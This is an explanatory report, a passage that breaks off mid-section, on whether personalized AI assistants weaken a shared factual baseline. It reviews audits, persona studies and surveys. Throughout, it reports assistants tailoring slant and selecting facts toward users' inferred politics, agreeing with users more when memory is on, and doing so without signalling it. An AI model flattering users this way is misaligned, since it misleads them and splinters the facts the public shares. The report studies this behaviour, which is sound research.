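# Keeping Facts Consistent Across Users of Personalized AI Assistants

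## What is a shared factual baseline, and how could personalized assistants weaken it?

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions in ordinary language. *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey for the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults used one in February 2026, and that 42% used one to search for information. The companies that run these assistants also personalize the answers. Personalization here means any change in an assistant's answer caused by information it has or infers about the user.

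Much personalization is harmless, such as giving a beginner a simpler explanation than an expert, or a cook in Leeds metric measures. It becomes a concern when it lowers cross-user consistency, the degree to which different users who ask the same factual question get the same facts. When consistency is low, people who vote in the same elections may argue from different facts without noticing.

### What the baseline is

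A shared factual baseline is the set of factual claims that most members of a public have encountered and can take for granted when they argue, such as who won the last election or roughly how high unemployment is. People must both know these facts and be able to assume that others have encountered them. Otherwise, every argument has to start by establishing what happened.

People can share a factual baseline without sharing values. Two voters can both accept that a tariff raised the price of washing machines and still disagree about whether the factory jobs it protected were worth the higher price. Because they accept the same facts, they are arguing about the same question, and each can follow the other's argument.

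A shared factual baseline also doesn't have to be accurate. For much of the twentieth century, doctors and patients took it for granted that stress caused stomach ulcers, and this belief was part of the baseline even though a bacterium and common painkillers cause most of them. Similarly, an assistant that gave all its users the same false inflation figure would be perfectly consistent. Accuracy doesn't guarantee a shared baseline either. If everyone in a country held only true beliefs about the economy, but each person held a different handful of them, the baseline would be thin. An assistant that never stated a falsehood could therefore still leave its users with few beliefs in common.

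In the United States, the shared factual baseline has problems that personalization did not cause. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found that 18% of adults trust federal information on inflation and the cost of living, down from 26% in 2024. Over the same two years, trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Anyone who blames assistants for a divided public has to show an effect beyond these changes.

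### How an answer comes to depend on the user

The trained model is usually the same for every user of a given product, but the text it receives along with a question differs. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou explain on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that companies often do not retrain a model for each individual. Instead, when a user sends a request, the software gathers saved memories, custom instructions, past conversations and other profile information and adds them to the model's working context. The model generates its answer from all of it. For example, a question about how tariffs have affected prices can reach the model along with any of this information.

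The wording of a question can affect the answer. One person types "How badly have tariffs hurt shoppers?" and another "Did tariffs really raise prices like the media said?" Each version carries an assumption that the answer may adopt. The language of the question matters too. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions in a set of 151,872 election answers from seven AI products. Wording is difficult for any consistency rule to address because people who phrase a question differently have not, strictly, asked the same one, but politics shapes how they phrase it.

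**Stated identity.** Some users tell the assistant their politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who went through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. That statement was in the model's context for the rest of the conversation.

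**Custom instructions** are notes that a user writes once in the settings and that the software attaches to every new conversation. People forget they have written them. By writing "I run a small import business, be blunt," a user requests a tone but also reveals an economic interest.

**Memory** is the feature that carries information from a user's past conversations into new ones. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT's memory system synthesizes earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. A remark about party loyalty in September could therefore affect the answer to a question about tariffs in December.

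A model can guess a user's politics from questions about a union contract or a hunting license, even if the user has never named a party, and it can act on that guess without stating it. CITP cites work by Chang and Chen (2026), which found that personalization affects responses even when they don't refer to it directly. In those cases, the user has no sign that the response was personalized.

**Location and account data.** CITP notes that models can often access a user's full name, general location and usage data even with memory off. Some of this data is useful, since prices, for example, differ between regions. But because the model can still use it, turning memory off does not produce a reference answer, which is the answer an assistant gives with all information about the user removed.

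Once an assistant has information about a person, its answers can lean that person's way, partly because of how the model was trained. Companies show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model toward the preferred kind. People tend to like being agreed with, so this training partly rewards agreement. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Johnson had noticed it, and told NPR that "ChatGPT is just kind of a people pleaser."

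Memory may make this worse. A 2026 study from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, described in The Scholarly Kitchen, compared five models with and without two weeks of conversations from 38 people as context. The models often agreed with the user more when they had this context. For three of the five, a condensed memory profile of the user produced the largest increase, while one model showed no significant change. The sample was small, and an answer can be more agreeable without containing different facts. Still, the differences between models suggest that sycophancy depends on design choices, which companies can change.

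Two answers can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks among them partly at random. One different pick early on can send the whole answer down another path. The difference this causes between two answers to the same question from the same user is sampling variation, and it is not personalization. Divergence, as researchers need to measure it, is the difference between answers given to different users beyond the difference found when one user asks twice. Two friends who compare phones over lunch can't do that subtraction. (CITP could, because its field audit, a test on real users' own accounts, put every question twice under each memory setting.)

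The friends may also be using different products. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 8% Grok. Within-provider divergence means differences among users of one company's assistant, and between-provider divergence means differences among the assistants of different companies. Between-provider divergence is more like the familiar difference between two newspapers. Gardner found substantial gaps in accuracy between platforms. Divergence caused by personalization is within-provider, and users have less reason to suspect it because they all opened the same app.

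### Four kinds of difference

Some differences between answers threaten the baseline more than others. Suppose that after a new tariff, imported washing machines cost 12% more, domestic manufacturers have raised their prices too, overall inflation has barely moved, and some foreign suppliers have cut prices on other goods to keep their customers. Two users ask how the tariff has affected prices.

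| Kind of difference | First user's answer | Second user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory claims | The tariff made imported washing machines 12% dearer. | The tariff did not raise the price of washing machines. |
| Selection of true claims | Imported machines cost 12% more, and domestic makers have raised prices too. | Inflation has barely moved, and some foreign suppliers have cut prices. |
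| Emphasis | All four facts, with the 12% rise in the first line. | All four facts, with steady inflation in the first line and the 12% rise in the last. |
| Style | All four facts in short, plain sentences. | All four facts in the same order, in an economist's vocabulary. |

Contradiction is the most alarming kind of inconsistency and, at least in principle, the easiest to deal with. One of the two answers is false, so anyone checking for accuracy will catch it without comparing answers across users.

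Selection is a harder problem because both answers in that row would pass a fact-check and leave their users well informed by the usual standard. But the first user hasn't seen the inflation figure and the second hasn't seen the price of washing machines, so when they argue, each will think the other is making things up. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR he worried that an assistant may select material that pushes people further the way they already lean, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

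When two answers differ only in emphasis, both users still receive all four facts, but they share a baseline in practice only if they read to the end. Someone who stops after two lines sees only the facts placed first, so the difference in emphasis becomes a difference in selection. This matters because CITP's audit traced the slant it found mainly to what answers emphasized.

Differences of style can help the baseline by getting the same facts to people who would have given up on the economist's version. The Scholarly Kitchen asks that systems keep preferences about tone, length and format separate from a user's beliefs and earlier conclusions. Length is the hardest of these preferences to separate from content, because an assistant asked for the tariff answer in one sentence has to leave something out, and is again selecting which facts the user sees.

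### What is new about an answer only one person sees

Newspapers have always selected and emphasized facts, often for partisan reasons, but a newspaper prints one text for all its readers, and a rival editor can buy a copy. Social media feeds show different posts to different people, and search engines may order links differently for each user, but everyone who opens a given post or page sees the same content, and a critic can quote it. An assistant writes new text for one person, and usually nobody else reads it. An economist who sees a misleading paragraph about tariffs in a newspaper may send an angry letter within the week, but no economist, journalist or opposing candidate will respond to the same paragraph in a private chat, because none of them knows it exists.

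Milano, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell described this problem for targeted advertising in *Epistemic Fragmentation Poses a Threat to the Governance of Online Targeting* (2021). In epistemic fragmentation, each consumer is isolated, seeing only the advertisements aimed at them. Consumers can't compare what they see, so they can't detect a misleading pattern that would be obvious if they saw many people's advertisements together. The paper argues that telling people to be careful will not fix this, since even a sophisticated consumer is vulnerable alone, and that platforms and regulators lack the context to spot the harm from outside.

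The comparison with assistants is imperfect. Assistants are worse in one respect, because an advertisement is a single text sent to many people, which a platform can put in a public archive, while an assistant's answer may be generated only once. They are better in another, because a user can argue back. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions and 33% ask about the reliability of a source. These questions could expose a one-sided answer, but they also bring more of the user's own framing into the next one.

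Links also let users go from a chatbot's private text to the original source. A Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories suggests that around four in ten people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original news source, if they describe their own habits correctly. The much-quoted figure of 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news. By the same measure, 19% of respondents click through from search and 17% from social media.

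Assistants could also strengthen the shared baseline. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes both the risk of a splintered public and the chance that chatbots make complex subjects accessible and show people a wider range of views. A handful of companies supply most of the answers, so if their assistants gave every user the same facts, people who read different newspapers, or none, would have a common source that they lack today.

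### How many people ask assistants about news and elections

CITP puts the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask." The lower figure comes from Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms. The higher figure comes from a report by the Carter Center and the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit.

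Question design can account for a gap that size. Pew asked only about chatbots and one election, in the present tense. Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves roughly 44% who sometimes do. The threshold for counting someone as a user matters just as much. Haner's (2026) *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* reports Pew's August finding that 3% of adults get news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes and 20% rarely. Pew's headline figure of 15%, up from 9% in 2025, excludes people who answered "rarely"; including them raises it to 35%.

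People also encounter AI text without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Broad measures like this are the relevant ones for estimating how many people an inconsistent answer could reach. Dependence on chatbots for news is much lower, with 1% of Americans naming them as their preferred way of getting it.

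Figures from elsewhere also depend on the question's wording. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 5,397 adults about the past month instead of the past week. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports Ofcom's result as 21% overall and 37% among people aged 25 to 34. The reported trends also differ. Press Gazette, citing the Reuters Institute's data, reports no growth in Britain or the United States, while Pew, which asked later in the year, found a clear American rise.

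People with strong political views are overrepresented among those who use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute found use at 16% among the very left-wing and 15% among the very right-wing, which it attributes partly to their greater interest in news. An assistant could also infer these users' politics quickly. Many people who consult chatbots about elections want to settle a factual dispute. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 71% of the adults who use chatbots this way were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere.

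## Do assistants give different users different facts?

Assistants do give different users different answers to the same political questions. Researchers have mostly measured slant, the degree to which an answer favors one political side through its claims, its selection of facts or its emphasis. Far fewer studies compare the facts that different users are given. For example, there is decent evidence that assistants give Democrats and Republicans slightly different accounts of a tariff, but very little evidence on whether they give them different figures for washing machine prices.

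### The Princeton field audit

The most realistic evidence comes from CITP's field audit of ChatGPT. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, the last days before the midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their party, ideology and voting intentions. The researchers did not give these replies to ChatGPT, so it could draw only on what it had learned from each person's use. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts and recorded ChatGPT's answers.

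Political scientists on the project chose the questions, which covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration ("How have the tariffs affected the country?"), advice on how to vote, and local election news, such as what happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, scored every answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). The judges received all four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which ones had used memory.

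Asking twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from sampling variation. Suppose the judges score a user's two answers with memory at −2 and −1, and the two without memory at 0 and +1. Across the four possible pairings of an answer with memory and one without, the scores differ by an average of 2 points. The two answers within each setting also differ by 1 point, which memory can't have caused. Subtracting that point leaves a memory effect of 1 point.

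The real effect was much smaller. On average, a personalized answer differed from an unpersonalized one by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two unpersonalized answers differed from each other. This is 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If memory made no difference, fewer than one audit in a thousand would produce a gap this large.

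That figure counts movement in either direction. CITP also found that memory made answers slightly friendlier to the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The statistical evidence for this is weaker, though it passes the usual threshold. If both groups moved equally far, memory put about 0.2 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of a point, between a typical Democrat's answer and a typical Republican's.

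An average this small could mean that almost every answer shifts too little to notice, or that one answer in thirty shifts by 3 points. The second possibility would be more worrying, and the average can't rule it out. One of the two examples that CITP published did shift by 3 points. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for. The judges scored the answer at 0 with memory off and at −3 with memory on, when ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. In the other example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got an answer that the judges scored at −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory moved that answer toward the user's side and made it more balanced, so a shift toward the user doesn't always make an answer more one-sided, especially if the unpersonalized answer already leans the other way.

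The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to voting-advice questions, both with memory on. About half of the 576 answers used memory, so the rate among personalized answers was below 1%.

Of the four kinds of difference, the audit mainly shows emphasis, but CITP reached that conclusion partly by elimination, after finding no substantial differences in sources or tone. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but these changes are too small to explain much. This doesn't rule out selection, because an answer can omit an inconvenient fact while citing the same sources in the same tone. The judges scored slant and didn't list which facts each answer contained, so readers can't tell from the audit whether a user got the inflation figure last or never got it.

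Memory changed slant most on questions about news. Before the audit, Columbia Journalism Review had pointed out that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the way chatbots present news, so the result is new, and other researchers have yet to repeat it. The audit also covered only one product over a few days, and its participants were people willing to install a researcher's extension. The use of AI judges is less of a problem, because a constant political lean in a judge would push all four scores the same way, and the subtraction would remove most of it. CITP still described the analysis as preliminary when it republished the post on November 18, and it warned that the numbers may change.

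The audit may understate what happens in ordinary use, for two reasons. ChatGPT still had account data when it answered without memory, so those answers weren't a true baseline. The extension also sent questions in the researchers' wording, whereas people normally write their own. Researchers need laboratory experiments to measure how much the wording matters, or which details about a user have the most effect.

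### What a model does with a user's politics

Laboratory studies mostly use persona audits, in which researchers describe invented users to a model and compare its answers. This lets them control what the model is told, but it tends to make the political signals much stronger than those in a real account.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) describes a persona audit that used ChatGPT's own memory and custom instructions. The researchers created one persona with typical Republican opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, one with typical Democratic opinions on the same subjects, and a neutral one with no opinions. No persona named a party. The researchers then asked eight questions that didn't directly concern those subjects, starting a new chat each time.

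ChatGPT's answers matched the politics it could infer for each persona. It used "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican persona and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic one. Even when the answers covered the same topics, their reasons and vocabulary differed. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects.

This is evidence of differences in emphasis and style, with some in selection, where one persona's answer raised a topic that the other's left out. The study was also small and used an older model, GPT-4o, with one account for each persona that used memory, and some of the differences must be sampling variation. Still, the researchers found that the pattern of differences matched the two parties' typical views. They also measured how similar the answers were, and found that the neutral persona's were closest to those of the Democratic persona with custom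 instructions. They took this as consistent with earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default. If so, personalization would move a Republican's answers further from the reference answer than a Democrat's.

The study also found that ChatGPT's memory could be erratic. The researchers repeated the Democratic persona's statements ten times, and ChatGPT stored none of them. When they argued with it about abortion, it saved a summary after eight messages, and then saved the persona's support for diversity programs after a single sentence. For the Republican persona, it stored nothing after eleven messages in favor of gun rights. Two users with equally strong opinions could therefore have ended up with very different profiles. ChatGPT's memory has changed since then, so these failures may be out of date.

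A profile can contain a person's opinions ("thinks new air-quality rules hurt local businesses") or a label ("older, religious, Republican"). A model that reacts to an opinion is agreeing with something the user said, while one that reacts to a label has to infer the user's opinions from a stereotype. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested opinions and labels separately on 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*.

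The researchers wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short, balanced news item attached. In one item, stricter air-quality standards led to a 22% rise in investment in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. The model had to comment on each item in up to 200 words under four conditions: the item alone, with a description of the user, with a first-person opinion, or with both. The descriptions came from a Pew typology that sorts Americans into nine political groups. The researchers also instructed the model not to mention the user's social category, so a reader would have had no obvious sign of tailoring. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

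A model that shifted a lot in response to opinions didn't necessarily shift a lot in response to labels, and some shifted a lot only in response to labels. A company could therefore train its assistant to resist a user's arguments, yet the assistant might still adjust its answers for "older Republicans" to match what those users supposedly want to hear. When the model had both a label and an opinion, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Each detail added to a profile may thus have less effect than the one before, though the judges agreed less with one another in this condition than in the others.

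Fu and colleagues also tried a possible remedy: assigning the model a political persona of its own. In the five models they tested this way, the persona changed the model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user could then shift it. So instructing an assistant to be a centrist would probably not stop it from leaning toward each user.

Every model received the same news item, so these differences are in which facts a model selects and emphasizes. The judges could separately flag selection bias, meaning that a comment presented one side's facts or arguments and left out the other's. But the main findings concern the overall political score, and the task asked for an opinion. A user who asks an assistant what happened to compliance costs might well get the 12% figure whatever their politics.

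### Wording can matter more than memory

In Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues' *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the researchers compared three ways in which a user can reveal their politics. Their test, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They ran it on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones. The starting point was a set of fairly neutral questions from each country's national election survey. The researchers then made three kinds of changes:

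- **Terminology.** One version of a question refers to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". Nothing else changes.
- **Premises.** One version mentions the pressure that immigration puts on public services, and the other mentions its contribution to economic growth.
- **Biography.** The question stays the same, but the model first reads a description of the user. The researchers generated 2,700 of these by varying ideology, race, gender, age and education.

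Models answered both on a five-point scale and in free text. Changing the terminology moved their stance by an average of 0.74 points, and changing the premise moved it by 1.14. The effect appeared in all ten models and in both formats. Changing only the terminology made open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The closed-model figure is probably the better guide to what most people encounter, since ChatGPT and Gemini, the two most popular assistants, run on closed models.

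The biographies had a similar effect. Every model with enough data to analyze moved in the liberal direction when a biography called the user liberal, and in the conservative direction when it called the user conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. That is mildly reassuring about assistants that know only a user's demographics, but less so about assistants that remember months of political conversation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also cite studies from Brazil and Germany in which models moved toward a user's declared politics, so the effect isn't confined to English.

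These numbers are far larger than the Princeton ones. Opposing terminology moved answers by about 18% of the available scale, while memory, by the estimate above, put a Democrat and a Republican about 3% of the scale apart. The two studies measured different things, and a model's answers are easier to move when it has to agree or disagree with a policy than when it is explaining tariffs. But some of the gap is probably real, because a loaded question reveals the user's politics directly, while memory contains mostly recipes, emails and homework, with an occasional political remark.

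If that is right, the Princeton figure measures only part of the difference between two real users, because they would also phrase their questions differently. The two effects may not be additive, given what Fu and colleagues found about combined signals. Turning off memory would not remove the larger effect, which comes from phrasing.

POLI-SHIFT mostly shows differences in stance, which don't fit neatly into the four kinds. A model that supports a border policy for one user and opposes it for another has contradicted itself on a matter of judgment, so a fact-checker couldn't say which answer was false. When a model writes freely, it will often cite different evidence when it changes sides. Users then get different selections of facts, which a stance score doesn't measure. The results for premises are the hardest to interpret because the two versions of a question contain different claims.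 A model that discusses public services because the user raised them may just be answering the question.

### The 2024 election

Researchers noticed these effects well before assistants had much memory. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, queried 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the presidential election and 22 ways to ask each one, which made more than 12,000 prompts. Some versions added a sentence about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic." The MIT-led team collected 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025).

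These sentences changed every model's answers to some degree. They affected Gemini models most, Claude models less and GPT models least. Answers varied most on questions about the significance of the election, the candidates and campaign events. Some groups also received answers closer to those a model gave when it knew nothing about the user, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models treat those groups as more typical of the public. These results show that answers varied with the user, but not how much of the variation was contradiction, selection, emphasis or style. Cen and colleagues also acknowledge that few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by stating their ethnicity.

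Two other findings from 2024 were that the models changed over time, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly, and that not every change matched an update a company had announced. Two people who ask the same question a week apart may therefore get different answers for reasons unrelated to who they are. The Princeton team avoided most of this problem by collecting everything within four days and comparing each person's answers with their own.

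The models could also contradict themselves without any influence from the user. Many refused to predict the winner, so the researchers asked how different groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions and calculated the result those answers implied. The same model's answers implied a Harris win for some exit-poll questions and a Trump win for others. These results are the closest thing to contradictory claims in the dataset, and they came from changing the question.

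All of those models predate July 2024, and companies have long since replaced them. Some of the same researchers now run a successor project, the LLM Election Observatory (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Every few days in the run-up to the 2026 midterms, the team asked popular chatbots a fixed set of questions while varying the user's location, party and identity. In September, the researchers told the New York Times that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy, and that they were still working out how to analyze the data rigorously (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). The project may eventually show whether newer models react less to a user's identity than the 2024 models did. Like most audits, though, it doesn't use real people's accounts, and consumer apps can behave differently from the models underneath them.

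None of these studies was designed to count the facts that each user received. A few projects try to compare facts directly, including ConsistencyAI, a benchmark that prompts models for facts on behalf of different invented users. For now, the clearest examples of assistants giving people different facts come from comparing different companies' products.

### Differences between companies

Anyone can compare two companies' assistants without access to private accounts, so journalists and campaign groups have done a lot of it. In June 2026, the Washington Post put contested political questions to six models and classified the arguments in their answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

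| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. It was the only model to offer an argument in favor when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer.

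The Post's test shows selection, but its method encouraged it. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, an item in a news digest, reports that the Post limited answers to 30 words and used programming interfaces with no personalization. Thirty words is barely enough for one argument, so a model that picked a side under that limit might present both in a normal answer. The labels are also debatable. The Decoder points out that some positions labeled right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer isn't always worse. The companies say they aim for neutrality. Vivek, writing for Digital Trends, reports that OpenAI described ChatGPT as objective by default, and that Anthropic and Google made similar statements about Claude and Gemini.

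The makers of two of the six models have promoted them as alternatives to a liberal mainstream. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles," and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" ideas. In the Post's test, this branding was a poor guide to the models' answers. Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning answers even more often. On transgender rights, however, Grok gave only right-leaning answers, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention, and evidently a company can make its assistant favor one side of a topic if it wants to.

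A test in October found a much sharper split. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. Convovo let the models search the web, told them to name one candidate without hedging, and asked about each race three times. When GPT chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) adds that the models differed starkly in how they searched and which sources they used, so they were probably working from different facts.

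This result is less stable than it seems. Both models refused to answer more than a fifth of the time. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one caused the refusals. The ChatGPT and Grok apps, which ordinary voters use, refused to answer the original question. That fits the Princeton audit, where ChatGPT almost never recommended anyone.

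The evidence on plain facts is less dramatic but more relevant here. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election website in 39.4% of its answers to voters' questions, while Google's AI did so in 55.6%. ChatGPT also gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, mostly because of Arizona's large and changing field. These differences are in which facts the answers include, and they affect whether a voter learns that a candidate exists. In 2024, Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* found something closer to contradiction when it presented five AI products with false rumors, including one about truckloads of fake ballots. Most of the products rejected or debunked the rumors, but ChatGPT did not, so a voter could have learned that a rumor was false from one app but not from another.

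### Which gap is bigger?

No study has measured both kinds of divergence on the same scale, so any comparison depends on an assumption. Suppose the Princeton judges would have given an answer with only left-leaning arguments a score of −1, a mild lean, and an answer with both sides a 0. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be about 0.7 points apart in the Post's test, roughly four times the gap that memory created between Democrats and Republicans using ChatGPT. If the judges would have given one-sided answers a −2, the multiple would be eight or nine. The 30-word limit probably inflates these multiples, which also depend heavily on the choice of models. Claude and Arya, for example, would score almost the same, even though Gab sells Arya to conservatives.

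Switching from one company's assistant to another's can probably change the slant of an answer more than turning on memory does, at least for some pairs of products. But the slant that memory adds matches each user's own politics.

Differences between companies and the effects of memory could also reinforce each other. If Republicans came to prefer Grok and Democrats ChatGPT, the two groups would get different answers because they used different assistants, and memory would then push each group's answers a little further in the same direction.

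## Do different answers lead people to believe different facts?

Two people who get different answers from an assistant may still end up believing the same things, and even if their beliefs differ, they may vote as they would have anyway. Researchers have tested for both effects for decades in studies of television, social media and search engines. In general, changing what people see can change what they know and sometimes what they think about an issue, but rarely which party they identify with.

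### How far apart are partisans already?

US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988 under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. In a 1988 national survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had gotten better since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Results like this persuaded many political scientists that partisans can't agree even on plain facts.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested another explanation, that some of these people knew the right answer but didn't give it. A Democrat may know that unemployment fell but say otherwise because the right answer feels like giving Reagan credit. Answering a factual question to support a side is called expressive responding. The researchers asked 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 about unemployment, the federal debt and similar matters. They paid a random subset $1 or $2 for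 each correct answer, and limited the time for each question so that people couldn't easily look things up.

Bias here is the percentage of answers that were flattering errors minus the percentage that were unflattering errors. Because George W. Bush was president, a Republican who guessed too low on unemployment made a flattering error, and one who guessed too high made an unflattering one. For Democrats it was the reverse. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were errors that suited their party and 28.1% were errors that didn't, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced it to 6.1 points. In 2008, another group got no money, only an on-screen message saying that accurate answers were really important, and this reduced bias about as much as the $2 did.

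Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found a larger effect in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). Paying people for correct answers cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When they also paid people a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%, which means much of the apparent disagreement came from people guessing in their party's favor.

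Prior and colleagues found that payments and appeals reduced bias among knowledgeable partisans, who had been the most biased without them, but made no difference to people who knew little about politics. This suggests that the knowledgeable partisans had the facts and hadn't been using them, rather than that paid respondents just report what they think the researchers believe.

This is only partly good news for the shared factual baseline, because someone who has to be paid $2 to admit that unemployment fell is not much easier to argue with than someone who never heard about it. It also complicates research on assistants, since a study that surveyed ChatGPT users without paying for correct answers could mistake party loyalty for the effect of something ChatGPT had told them.

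Many people also have no firm belief about the news. In 11 monthly surveys for *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) showed 15,000 participants a true and a fake story about recent political news and asked them to pick the true one. About 47% confidently picked the true story, 3% confidently picked the fake one, and the other half were unsure. Social and economic differences between participants mattered much more than whether a story suited their party.

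Party matters more when an election is near, though. Nieman Lab describes a related paper by Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat, which used news quizzes from during and around the 2020 campaign. Outside election season, people were 4% more likely to pick the true story if it favored their party, compared with 11% in the days before the election. Voters also have the most reason to ask an assistant about candidates in those days.

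### What happened when the news changed

When American television had only a few channels, many people watched the evening news because nothing else was on. Cable gave them other options. Prior argued in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that this widened the gap in political knowledge between people who like news and people who don't. Prior asked 2,358 Americans to rank ten types of television program, tested their political knowledge in 2002, and tested most of them again in 2003.

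Among people with neither cable nor home internet access, a preference for entertainment had little effect on what they knew. Among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who disliked it, after accounting for what they had known a year earlier. The equivalent difference between the most and least educated people was about 9%. The study was observational, so people who chose to get cable may have differed in ways that Prior didn't measure. When Prior repeated the analysis with other surveys, cable again widened the knowledge gap but internet access did not.

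Like cable, assistants let people choose their topics, so a person who never asks about tariffs gets no facts about tariffs. A consistency rule can't change this. Even if every assistant gave everyone the same answer to the same question, people who are curious about politics would learn much more than people who aren't.

Cable also changed how people voted. This is hard to show by comparing Fox News viewers with everyone else, because people who choose Fox are usually conservative already. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel numbers instead. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and Fox's number varied from place to place, largely because of when each cable system had upgraded its equipment and negotiated with new channels. Fox's number didn't predict how an area had voted in 1996, before Fox arrived, or how much local satellite subscribers, who had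 a different channel lineup, watched Fox. So the number affected how much cable subscribers watched Fox almost independently of their existing politics.

A moderately better position (one standard deviation) led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox per week. That raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers it affected. The same calculation for MSNBC, a liberal channel, gave a highly uncertain effect of about zero.

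Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how viewers choose channels and how the channels change them. It implies that without Fox News on cable, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. These figures are much less certain than the first one, because they extrapolate from small differences in viewing to a world with no Fox at all.

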